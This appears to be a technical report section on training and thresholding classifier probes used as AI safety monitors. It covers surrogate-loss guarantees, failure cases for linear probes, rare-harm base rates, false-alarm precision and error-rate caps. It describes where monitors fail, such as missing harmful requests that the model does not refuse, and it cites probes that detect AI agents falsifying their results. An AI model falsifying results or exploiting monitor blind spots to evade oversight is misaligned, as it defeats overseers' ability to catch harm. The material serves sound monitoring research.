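The theorem is more useful for choosing a training loss than for checking a finished monitor, because counting mistakes on the same labelled exchanges estimates the 21% directly. If training can bring the surrogate risk down to $R_\varphi^*$, the theorem shows that minimising cross-entropy leads to the lowest error rate on any population, but that minimising the kinked exponential loss may not. Approximation error usually prevents a linear probe from reaching $R_\varphi^*$.

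## Linear probes and other restricted classifiers

For a linear probe, approximation error can keep the previous section's bound on excess error from shrinking to zero. Worse, the linear score with the lowest surrogate risk may not be the one with the fewest errors, so training can fail to find a better linear probe.

### A probe that training gets wrong

Take a single feature $x$ and a score $wx$ with no intercept. In 99% of cases $x = 0.01$ and the label is $+1$. In the other 1%, $x = 1$ and the label is $-1$. Any positive $w$ is wrong only on the rare cases, so an error rate of 1% is available. The surrogate risk is

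$$R_\varphi(w) = 0.99\,\varphi(0.01w) + 0.01\,\varphi(-w),$$

and its slope at $w = 0$ is

$$\varphi'(0)\,\mathbb{E}[yx] = \varphi'(0)\,(0.0099 - 0.01) = -0.0001\,\varphi'(0).$$

Every calibrated convex loss has $\varphi'(0) < 0$, so this slope is positive. Since the risk is convex, training therefore gives a negative $w$. The resulting classifier gets the rare cases right and the other 99% wrong.

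The logistic loss reaches its minimum at about $w = -0.02$, where the risk is half a millionth of a nat lower than at $w = 0$. A tiny positive $w$ has almost the same training loss and an error of 1%.

The theorem for unrestricted classifiers still holds here, but it rules out practically no error rate. Each of the two inputs determines its label, so $R^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ are both zero. The excess logistic risk is about 0.693 nats, which is $\psi(1)$, the level at which the bound allows an error rate of 1. Nearly all of this excess is approximation error, because no score of the form $wx$ can classify both kinds of case correctly.

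More data does not help. A sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no extreme case, and training on such a sample gives a positive $w$. With a large enough sample, training reliably finds the minimum of the population loss, where the error is 99%. Penalizing large weights does not help either, because the usual squared penalty has zero slope at $w = 0$ and so does not change the sign of the loss's slope there.

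At $w = -0.02$, the common cases score −0.0002 and the rare ones −0.02, so the ranking is perfect (AUROC 1). Moving the threshold to −0.01 removes every error, and adding an intercept would too.

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give a mirrored version that neither repair can fix. With the same numbers it looks like this:

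| $x$ | Share of cases | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | +1 |
| −0.01 | 49.5% | −1 |
| 0.01 | 49.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | −1 |

Flipping the signs of both $x$ and $y$ leaves this population unchanged, so adding an intercept cannot lower the minimum of a convex loss. As before, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is −0.0001, training picks a negative $w$, and the error is 99%, compared with 1% for a positive $w$. The AUROC is now 0.02, and even the best threshold for the trained score gives an error of 49.5%.

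The general result covers every convex loss. For any $\nu > 0$, however small, there are populations on which some linear classifier has error $\nu$ but the surrogate minimiser's error is arbitrarily close to 100%. The population can be the training sample itself, so the failure already appears in the training error.

A few extreme cases can tilt a probe's direction and still leave it looking good enough to use, so that nobody notices that another linear probe would have made fewer mistakes. This harm is more realistic than a probe that gets 99% of its own training set wrong, because no developer would deploy such a probe.

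### Rare extreme activations

The example needs a feature that is small in most cases and a hundred times larger in a few. Language models have features with that range. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation. Their size varies a lot between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B.

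Most of these activations should do little harm to a probe, because they barely vary with the input. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), they sit at fixed positions, often on the first token, a full stop or a newline. Replacing them with their average over many samples hardly changes the model's performance. A coordinate with the same value on every exchange works like an intercept, and a developer can subtract its mean or drop the coordinate.

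However, averaging over tokens can turn such a constant into a rare extreme. Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 on the first token of every prompt and close to zero on the rest. Its average is about 4 for a prompt of 2,000 tokens and about 400 for a prompt of 20. If very short prompts are rare in the training set and mostly have the same label, this coordinate matches the example.

Rescaling the coordinate has no effect, since the weight rescales to match. If the developer instead clips $x$ at 0.1, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ becomes $0.0099 - 0.001 = 0.0089$, so minimizing any calibrated convex loss gives a positive $w$ and the 1% error.

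Another option is to limit the loss from any one case, for example with the S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(km)$. In the one-feature example, its risk is lowest as $w$ grows without limit, which is the correct solution. But the slope of the risk at $w = 0$ is still positive, so gradient descent from there moves in the wrong direction and gets stuck near $kw = -0.1$ with 99% error. It has to start above $kw = 0.1$ to find the correct solution.

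### Guarantees that depend on a margin

The failure depends on the common cases being very close to the boundary relative to the size of the extreme cases. Ben-David and colleagues therefore ask what training can guarantee when some linear classifier is right by a clear margin on most cases.

Scale the inputs so that none is longer than 1. Let $B$ be a limit on the length of the weight vector, and let $\nu$ be the share of cases for which $y(w^\top x + b) < 1$. These are the cases that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by a distance of less than about $1/B$. For the hinge loss they show that the trained classifier's error is at most

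$$(B+1)\,\nu.$$

The good classifier has zero hinge loss on any case beyond the margin. If its scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, its loss on every other case is at most $B+1$, so its hinge risk is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The trained classifier's hinge risk is no higher, and the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the trained classifier's error rate is also at most $(B+1)\nu$.

With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1\%$, the error is at most 1.1%. In the mirrored example, $B = 100$ and $\nu = 1\%$, so the bound is 101%, which is uninformative. No convex loss, including the hinge loss, has any guarantee once $\nu$ reaches $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.99% here. Clipping works by reducing $B$. Capping the extremes at a tenth of their size lowers $B$ to 10 and the bound to 11%.

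The argument never uses linearity, so it also covers small neural networks whose scores stay in the same range.

For every convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct a population on which the error is at least $\nu(B+1)/2$ or one half, whichever is smaller. Switching from the hinge loss to another convex loss can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

It can also make the guarantee much worse. A strongly convex loss is one whose curvature stays above some positive constant $\lambda$, as with the squared loss. The cost of a wrong case then grows with the square of its distance from the boundary, so a few distant cases can outweigh many near ones. If the slope of such a loss is at most $L$ for margins between −1 and 1, its worst-case error is at least

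$$\min\left\{\frac{\lambda}{64L}\,\nu\,(B-1)^2,\ \frac1{16}\right\}.$$

The squared hinge loss also has a bound that grows with $B^2$, and the bound for the exponential loss grows exponentially in $B$. With $B = 500$ and $\nu = 0.01\%$, minimizing the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 5%, while minimizing the squared hinge loss gives an error of at least 12.5% on some population. The constants are loose, so the difference is provable only when $B$ is large.

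Cross-entropy performs fairly well because the logistic loss is nearly linear for badly misclassified cases, so it behaves like the hinge loss when $B$ is large. The hinge argument also works for cross-entropy if we multiply the good classifier's scores by a constant $k$. Cases beyond the margin then have a loss of at most $\ln(1+e^{-k})$, and the others have a loss of at most $\ln(1+e^{kB})$. Dividing the resulting bound on the average loss by $\ln 2$ gives a bound on the error. For $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.1\%$, the best choice is $k \approx 4.6$, which gives a bound of 8%, compared with 1.1% for the hinge loss.

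These failures can also occur on less contrived data. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) gives a population with bounded inputs and equal spread in every direction on which the logistic minimiser has an error of at least $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}/(60\pi)$, where OPT is the lowest error of any linear classifier without an intercept. With that constant, the lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%, so the result matters more for the theory of rates than for a probe with ordinary error.

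Ji and colleagues also show that the error falls to a constant multiple of OPT if the density of the inputs varies smoothly with direction. When it does not, a second round of training with a hinge-type loss, started from the logistic solution, achieves nearly the same error. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that the error of convex surrogates gets worse as the tails of the input distribution grow heavier, and gives a non-convex loss that avoids this problem on a broad family of populations.

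### H-consistency bounds

Margin guarantees compare the trained probe's error with the margin error of a good probe. H-consistency bounds keep the form of the previous section's theorem and replace the best possible classifier with the best one in the set $H$. (This $H$ is the set that training searches, not the function $H(\eta)$.) Write $R^*(H)$ and $R_\varphi^*(H)$ for the lowest 0-1 and surrogate risks in the set. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, and Mao and colleagues study bounds of the form

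$$R(f) - R^*(H) + M(H) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*(H) + M_\varphi(H)\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is an increasing concave function. The extra terms are minimizability gaps. For the surrogate loss the gap is

$$M_\varphi(H) = \inf_{g\in H} R_\varphi(g) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{g \in H} C_{\eta(X)}\big(g(X)\big)\Big],$$

and $M(H)$ is the same quantity for the 0-1 loss. The first term uses one classifier for the whole population, while the second is free to use a different member of $H$ for each input. The gap is the cost of having to settle on one. It is never negative and never larger than the approximation error. It vanishes when $H$ contains all measurable functions, and also in the realizable case, where some member of $H$ fits the population perfectly.

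For an ordinary linear probe, the improvement over the earlier theorem is smaller than the notation suggests. With an unrestricted intercept, some linear score gives any chosen value to any single input. The second term of the gap is then $R_\varphi^*$, and the gap equals the whole approximation error. Substituting this into the bound, and doing the same for the 0-1 loss, leaves

$$R(f) - R^* \le \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big),$$

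which is the unrestricted bound again. The 99% example shows what this means in practice. The trained score has the lowest surrogate risk in its set, so $R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*(H)$ is zero, yet its error is 98 percentage points above the best in the set. The gap of 0.693 nats is what keeps the inequality true.

The bounds do give a new result when $H$ limits the scores themselves. Suppose the monitor in the three-type example comes from the set of all classifiers with scores between −2 and 2. The best score for type A is then −2 instead of −3.9, and the monitor already gives −2. It also gives type C the best score allowed. Only the 0.0135 nats from type B remain, instead of 0.048, so the bound on excess error falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The true excess error is 0.06. There is no gap here because each input can take any score in the range regardless of the others.

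Zhong works out the function for linear scores with $\|w\| \le W$ and an intercept between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Under the hinge loss, the right-hand side becomes the bracketed quantity divided by $\min(\beta, 1)$. Under the logistic loss, the transform is the usual one up to an excess error of $\tanh(\beta/2)$, which is 0.76 for $\beta = 2$, and is linear above that. The limit on the weights doesn't affect these functions because they must hold for every input, including $x = 0$, where the score equals the intercept. The guarantee disappears as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

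For neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero), Zhong finds the same formulas with $\Lambda\beta$ in place of $\beta$, where $\Lambda$ limits the total size of the output weights and $\beta$ limits the offset inside the hidden units.

A developer cannot compute the gap from these results. For a linear probe, the developer can estimate $R_\varphi^*(H)$ well, but the other term in the gap is as hard to observe as $R_\varphi^*$, and equals it when the probe is unrestricted. Zhong writes that we "cannot hope to estimate or minimize" the gap.

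### Surrogates that survive a restriction

Economists face a similar problem when fairness or interpretability requirements limit the rules that an agency may use. The best permitted rule may then be worse than the best possible one. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2024) study which surrogate losses still yield the best permitted rule when minimized.

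Suppose first that the only restriction is on which sets of inputs the classifier may flag, and that scores can otherwise take any value between −1 and 1. Flagging an input with harm probability $\eta$ instead of passing it changes the error there by $1-2\eta$ and the lowest achievable surrogate loss there by some amount $\Delta(\eta)$. Ranking the permitted sets by error and by lowest achievable surrogate loss gives the same order on every population only if $\Delta(\eta)$ is a positive constant times $1-2\eta$. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, among classification-calibrated losses, only the hinge loss and its scaled or shifted versions meet this condition.

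In their example, three inputs are equally common, and each permitted rule flags nothing, only input 2, inputs 1 and 2, or all three. The last column gives the corresponding figures for the logistic loss.

| Input | $\eta$ | Change in error if flagged | Change in logistic loss if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| All three | | +0.2 | −0.02 |

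The best permitted rule is to flag nothing, which has an error of 47%. Minimizing the logistic loss instead leads to flagging everything, with an error of 53%, because this loss gives too much weight to the clear-cut input 0. Kitagawa and colleagues report the same mistake for the exponential and truncated quadratic losses, while minimizing the hinge loss gives the correct rule.

This favorable result for the hinge loss doesn't extend to linear probes, which restrict the scores as well as the flagged sets. In a second example, the three inputs lie at 0, 1 and 2, with harm probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and the score must be a non-decreasing straight line between −1 and 1. The best such rule flags only the last input and is wrong 33% of the time. Minimizing the hinge loss gives the scores −1, 0 and +1. Kitagawa and colleagues count a score of zero as a flag, so this rule flags the last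 two inputs and is wrong 53% of the time.

The published example therefore depends on how ties are broken, since a rule that lets a score of zero pass would be optimal. The conclusion also holds without a tie. If the middle input moves from 1 to 1.2, its score under the hinge loss becomes 0.2, and training yields the 53% rule.

For any convex calibrated loss, Kitagawa and colleagues construct a set of rules and a population for which surrogate training misses the best possible rule (one with the Bayes risk), even though the set contains it.

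They also give two conditions that together restore the hinge loss's guarantee. Applying any threshold to any score in the set must produce a permitted rule, and the set must contain, for each permitted rule, a score that represents it using only the values −1 and +1. Linear scores fail the second condition. Passing them through a steep S-shaped function nearly satisfies it, but the hinge loss of the result is again the $1-\tanh(km)$ loss, whose training problem is non-convex.

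Monotone scores satisfy both conditions, and training them with the hinge loss reduces to a linear program. A developer could use this result directly to combine several monitors so that a higher score from any of them never removes a flag.

### Nearly linear concepts and richer probes

These populations may be very different from the activations of a large model. Many researchers think that large models represent concepts as directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). If a model represents harmfulness this way, a linear probe has little approximation error, and the difficulties above mostly go away.

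*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) supports the use of linear probes, citing the success of linear readouts across many tasks and evaluations in which features from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many rarely active features) did not consistently beat simple linear baselines. It also proposes an explanation based on the architecture of the models being probed.

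A successful probe is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than it looks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present in the activations from whether a linear probe can read it. Even when a linear probe can read the information, we may learn little about how the model organises its activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that with enough features, even random ones, a linear readout can recover almost any smooth target. A target recovered this way may account for only a small share of the variation in the activations.

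A monitor's developer can ignore how the model organises its concepts as long as the probe works on fresh cases, but the share of variation along the probe's direction still affects the guarantees. A direction that accounts for little of the variation tends to leave a small margin relative to the length of the activation vectors, and so a large $B$. If cases differ by about 1 along the useful direction while a single coordinate reaches 8,000, then $B$ is around 8,000, and the hinge guarantee is uninformative unless $\nu$ is below about 0.0125%. If that coordinate is constant, removing it loses no information and can greatly lower $B$.

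When a linear score is not good enough, one option is a richer probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes evidence that non-linear probes find information that linear ones miss, but warns that a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed because of its own power and not because of the activations. As a safeguard, it proposes using only families of probes that stay the same under a linear change of coordinates, such as polynomials of a fixed degree.

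Greater flexibility reduces approximation error but usually raises estimation error. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 parameters and can fit any labels on 4,097 examples in general position. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which linear probes reached high accuracy on random control tasks by exploiting the number of dimensions. It adds that probes are sensitive to regularisation, class imbalance and the data split.

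Adding all squares and products of the 4,096 coordinates gives the probe about 8.4 million more weights. That is roughly 120 for every one of the 70,000 prompts in the initial biological-weapons training set of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. Counting weights exaggerates the danger if the developer penalises large ones, because estimation error then depends more on the size of the weights than on their number. Ben-David and colleagues give a bound of this kind for a hinge-trained classifier on $n$ examples. Its expected error is at most

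$$2(B+1)\,\nu + O\!\left(\frac{B^2}{n}\right).$$

Suppose a linear probe has $B = 5$ and $\nu = 1\%$, and a richer probe has $B = 20$ and $\nu = 0.1\%$. Switching to the richer probe lowers the first term of the bound from 12% to 4.2% but makes the second term sixteen times larger. If the unknown constant in the second term were 1, the richer probe would have the better bound only with more than about 4,800 examples.

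In practice the developer can train both probes and compare their errors on fresh labelled cases.

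## Rare harms, unequal costs and the choice of threshold

Error rates are a good way to compare two probes when harmful and benign exchanges are about equally common. In real traffic harm is rare, so the error rate is a poor measure of how much of it a monitor misses. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.01% but misses every harmful exchange.

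### From a bound on error to a bound on misses

Missed harmful exchanges make up a share $\pi \cdot \text{FNR}$ of all traffic, and they can't outnumber the monitor's mistakes. So

$$\text{FNR} \le \frac{R(f)}{\pi}.$$

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a developer needs an error rate of at most 0.00001 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%. Write $e$ for the excess surrogate risk in nats. If the Bayes risk is close to zero, practically all of the error is excess error, and the logistic bound $\sqrt{2e}$ falls to 0.00001 only when $e$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. On a balanced set, where half the exchanges are harmful, an error rate of 5% is enough, which requires an $e$ of 0.00125. The requirement on $e$ is 25 million times stricter in the first case because the base rates differ by a factor of 5,000 and inverting the square root squares that factor.

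The square-root bound is pessimistic here. If the input fully determines the label, the simpler bound $R_\varphi(f)/\ln 2$ applies, and the loss has to be below $7 \times 10^{-6}$ nats on real traffic or 0.035 on the balanced set. These two limits still differ by a factor of 5,000. A monitor that ignores its input and gives every exchange a 0.01% chance of harm has a loss of only 0.001 nats on this traffic, so a tiny training loss doesn't show that a monitor is good.

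When harmful exchanges are hard to recognise, a monitor can have zero excess error and still miss all of them. Take the three-type example and make harm rarer without changing what harmful and benign exchanges look like. Type C still contains 58% of the harmful exchanges and 3% of the benign ones. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only 0.2% of type C exchanges are harmful, and the share is even lower in types A and B. Since $\eta$ is below one half for every type, the rule with the lowest error rate flags nothing, so a monitor that never flags an exchange has zero excess error.

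### Balanced training data

The usual remedy is to train on a much higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic contains, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did when they made half of their training prompts harmful. On a balanced set, the error rate is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, so if the error rate is 5%, neither can exceed 10%.

These limits carry over to deployment if each class has the same distribution there as in training. The false negative rate depends only on the harmful exchanges and the false positive rate only on the benign ones, so changing the proportion of harmful exchanges affects neither. It does change the estimated probability of harm. Moving from a balanced set to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 divides the odds of harm by 9,999 for every input, which lowers the ideal logistic score by 9.2. An exchange that scores 0 on the balanced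 scale has a 0.01% chance of harm in deployment, and harm is more likely than not only if the score is above 9.2.

There is good evidence that the assumption can fail. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measures detection separately on the harmful requests that the protected model fails to refuse, because a monitor only makes a difference on these. Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier, looks acceptable on the whole benchmark but misses nineteen in twenty of these requests. The two sets of harmful requests differ in ways that affect detection, so a miss rate measured on one doesn't carry over to the other. Stacking several monitors didn't fix this because they tended to miss the same requests.

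Classes with balanced labels can also differ in irrelevant ways. In the same experiments, adding indirect wording only to the harmful text taught a classifier to treat that style as unsafe, and adding it only to the harmless text taught the classifier to treat it as safe. Including every style of wording under both labels worked better, but the classifier then needed further training to stop reacting to alarming words in safe text.

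### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of 10% would be unusable in most services, however good the balanced error looks. The reason is precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
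|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

When harms are rare, lowering the false positive rate helps far more than perfecting detection, which hardly helps. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

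Lowering the false positive rate can greatly reduce the detection rate, even for a monitor that ranks cases well. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests linear probes on recordings of AI agents that sometimes falsify their results. The probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979. It detects 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. These false positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag 18% of harmless 20-turn runs.

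One true alarm in 106 may be acceptable if a flag only adds a conversation to a review queue, but it would be unworkable for a monitor that interrupts the model at every flag. The self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues operates close to this point, catching 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. It also gives each conversation a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst ones.

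### Unequal costs

To make this precise, let a false alarm cost $c$ and a missed harm cost $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Flagging an exchange with harm probability $\eta$ has an expected cost of $c(1-\eta)$, and letting it pass has an expected cost of $(1-c)\eta$. Flagging is cheaper exactly when

$$\eta > c,$$

and a wrong decision costs $|\eta - c|$ more than the right one. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, $c$ is 0.01 and the monitor should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of harm.

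At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right score threshold for a probe trained on balanced data is $\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + 9.2$, which is 4.6 when $c$ is 0.01. A threshold of 0 is right only if a missed harm is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Some developers may well hold that view about weapons of mass destruction, but it is a judgement about costs, and developers who train on balanced data and leave the threshold at 0 make it implicitly.

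Sometimes a false alarm does more harm than a missed error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) considers a monitor that inserts a marker of doubt into a model's reasoning wherever it suspects an error. Markers on sound steps disrupt correct reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 56% to 59% of the monitor's flags, depending on the prompt, must be correct before its interventions improve overall accuracy. This break-even precision plays the role of $c$, but it applies to the average over all flags, not to each one. A monitor whose flags are correct 60% of the time can still flag many steps that have only a 30% chance of error, and leaving those steps unmarked would improve accuracy further.

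### One logistic loss for every threshold

The total cost of a monitor's mistakes is

$$R_c(f) = c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + (1-c)\,\pi\,\text{FNR},$$

and its cost-weighted regret is $R_c(f) - R_c^*$, the amount by which this exceeds the lowest achievable cost. A developer may not know $c$ when training starts, or may change it later. With the logistic loss this does no damage to the guarantee.

Let $q = \sigma(f(x))$ be the monitor's estimated probability of harm, and let the monitor flag when $q > c$. If its decision at some input differs from the best one, then $\eta$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of $c$. The distance from $\eta$ to $c$ is therefore at most the distance from $\eta$ to $q$. Zhang's inequality from the section on surrogate loss bounds limits that second distance, because the excess logistic loss at an input is at least $2(\eta-q)^2$. Together these give

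$$|\eta - c| \;\le\; |\eta - q| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,(\text{excess loss at } x)}.$$

Inputs with the right decision have no regret, so the right-hand side bounds the regret at every input. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, by Jensen's inequality, and so

$$R_c(f) - R_c^* \le \sqrt{e/2} \qquad \text{for every } c.$$

Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, prove this for a family of losses. A loss is proper if the true probability is always a best estimate under it. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, calls a proper loss strongly proper if the excess loss is also at least $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\eta-q)^2$ for some constant $\lambda$. The bound is then $\sqrt{2e/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is 4 for the logistic and exponential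 losses and 8 for the squared loss. At $c = \frac12$ the error rate is twice the weighted cost, so for $\lambda = 4$ the bound on the error rate is $\sqrt{2e}$, as before.

In the original three-type example, $e$ is 0.048, so the regret is at most 0.155 at every threshold. The largest true regret is 0.050, when $c$ is just below 12%. The cause is the monitor's overestimate for type A (12% instead of 2%), which was harmless at the usual threshold but makes the monitor flag all everyday use when $c$ is 10%.

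The guarantee is less useful when harm is rare, because never flagging then has a low cost on this scale. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a $c$ of 0.01, that cost is 0.000099, and the bound falls below it only when $e$ is less than about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Balanced training helps here too. If each class has the same distribution in deployment as in the balanced set, the regret on real traffic is about 0.02 times the regret on the balanced set at the matching threshold. The bound then reaches the cost of never flagging when $e$ on the balanced set is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

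A bound that covers every $c$ is also loose for small $c$. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the best possible inequality for each $c$ separately. For the logistic loss and a $c$ of at most one half, it implies that a regret of $r$ requires an excess loss of at least the relative entropy between probabilities of $c+r$ and $c$. With $c$ at 0.01 and $e$ at 0.001, the general bound on regret is 0.022, which is worse than the maximum regret of 0.01 from flagging everything. The sharper inequality gives a bound of 0.005.

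Choosing a different proper loss probably won't remove the square root. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of these losses, the estimated probabilities can't approach the true ones at a faster rate. The linear rate of the linear-core losses is consistent with this result because it comes from a corner in the function $H(\eta)$ at $\eta = \frac12$ and holds only at that threshold. At any other fixed threshold, the rate is again a square root.

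These results extend to monitors that sort exchanges into several categories of harm. *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) derives bounds for the case where the table of costs is used only to turn estimated probabilities into a verdict, so a developer can change the costs without retraining the monitor.

### Why hinge scores are different

The hinge loss has the better bound at $c = \frac12$, but its optimal scores, $+1$ and $-1$, show only whether $\eta$ is above or below $\frac12$. *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes the loss as "indifferent to distinct values of the class probability".

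In the three-type example, types A and B share the score $-1$, so no threshold can separate them. When $c = 0.1$, the best rule flags B and C but not A, at a cost of 0.029. The best threshold on the hinge scores flags everything, at a cost of 0.069. The excess hinge risk is therefore zero, but the regret is 0.04.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński saw the same thing in a simulation with 25 distinct inputs and randomly drawn values of $\eta$. They trained with each loss and then tuned the threshold on separate data, using two measures for which one half is generally the wrong threshold. As the sample grew to 10,000, the regret went to zero for the logistic loss but levelled off above zero for the hinge loss.

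Results for linear classifiers are more mixed. A linear score can't reproduce the jump from $-1$ to $+1$, so it often keeps some information about $\eta$ by accident. In a second simulation, with linear models, hinge training came close to the best result on one of the two measures. But on some unbalanced populations it set every weight to zero and gave all inputs the same score. On two real data sets, Kotłowski and Dembczyński found very little difference between the losses. A hinge-trained probe may therefore work well enough after a change of threshold, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

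### Losses for a cost fixed in advance

If the developer knows $c$ before training, the hinge loss is a good option again. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) extends the theory of Bartlett and colleagues to this case. Scott keeps the threshold at 0 and changes the loss so that the sign of the best score matches the sign of $\eta - c$.

A loss is calibrated for cost $c$ if, at every $\eta$ other than $c$, the best score on the wrong side of zero has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. As before, calibration is exactly the condition for a useful bound,

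$$\psi_c\big(R_c(f) - R_c^*\big) \le R_L(f) - R_L^*,$$

where $R_L$ is the risk under the new loss $L$. The function $\psi_c$ comes from the same construction as the ψ-transform, with one complication. Inputs at $c+r$ and $c-r$ may now have different surrogate costs for the same regret $r$, and the bound has to use the smaller one.

Scott shows that multiplying any loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense by $1-c$ for harmful cases and by $c$ for benign ones gives a loss calibrated for cost $c$. The weighted hinge loss keeps its linear rate, with regret at most the excess surrogate risk.

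For convex losses there is again a test based on slopes at zero. Let $L_1$ and $L_{-1}$ be the losses for harmful and benign cases as functions of the score. If both have a slope at zero, the loss is calibrated for cost $c$ if and only if

$$L_1'(0) < 0 < L_{-1}'(0) \quad\text{and}\quad c\,L_1'(0) + (1-c)\,L_{-1}'(0) = 0.$$

This test catches a mistake that is easy to make with unbalanced data. Suppose a developer uses $\varphi(f)$ for harmful cases and $\varphi(-2f)$ for benign ones, to treat the two classes differently. The condition then holds only at $c = \frac23$, so the developer has, perhaps unintentionally, treated a false alarm as twice as bad as a missed harm. Halving the loss for benign cases brings $c$ back to one half. Scott, following earlier work by Steinwart, likewise points out that the class weights that perform well on an unbalanced data set need not match the true costs.

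With an unrestricted classifier and the logistic loss, weighting the classes has the same effect as moving the threshold after training, because it only adds the same constant to every optimal score. For a linear probe the two can differ, because weights change which cases most influence training and so can change the probe's direction, while moving the threshold leaves the direction fixed.

### Capping one error rate

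Many developers would struggle to state $c$ but can say how many false alarms their users will tolerate. They can use Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps one error rate at a level $\alpha$ and minimises the other. If the developer caps the false positive rate, the best rule again flags the exchanges with the highest $\eta$, and the cap determines the threshold.

If the threshold is the lowest one that at most a share $\alpha$ of the benign test cases exceed, the true false positive rate can still be above $\alpha$. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) show this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. The true rate was above 5% about half the time, and cross-validation did no better.

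Their alternative needs $n$ benign cases that played no part in training. Sort their scores from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th as the threshold, where $k$ is the smallest rank for which

$$\Pr(N \ge k) \le \delta.$$

Here $N$ is a binomial count, the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1-\alpha$.

The true false positive rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To see why, let $t$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all benign exchanges exceed. The false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if the threshold falls below $t$, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ scores to fall below $t$. Each does so with probability at most $1-\alpha$, so the chance that $k$ or more do is at most $\Pr(N \ge k)$. The argument works for any score, however the developer trained it.

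Even the highest of the $n$ scores is a safe threshold only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. At 95% confidence, that takes 59 benign cases for a cap of 5% and 2,995 for a cap of 0.1%. At the 0.1% cap, the rule flags 4 of 10,000 cases, while the obvious method would flag 10. With 100,000 cases it flags 83 instead of 100, so the relative gap between them shrinks as the sample grows. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this rule.

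Benign cases are easy to collect when harm is rare, because a random sample of traffic is almost entirely benign. Any harmful exchanges in the sample tend to have high scores, which raise the threshold and lower the false positive rate. But the rule assumes that cases are independent and come from an unchanging population. Ten thousand exchanges from a few hundred users provide less information than 10,000 independent ones.

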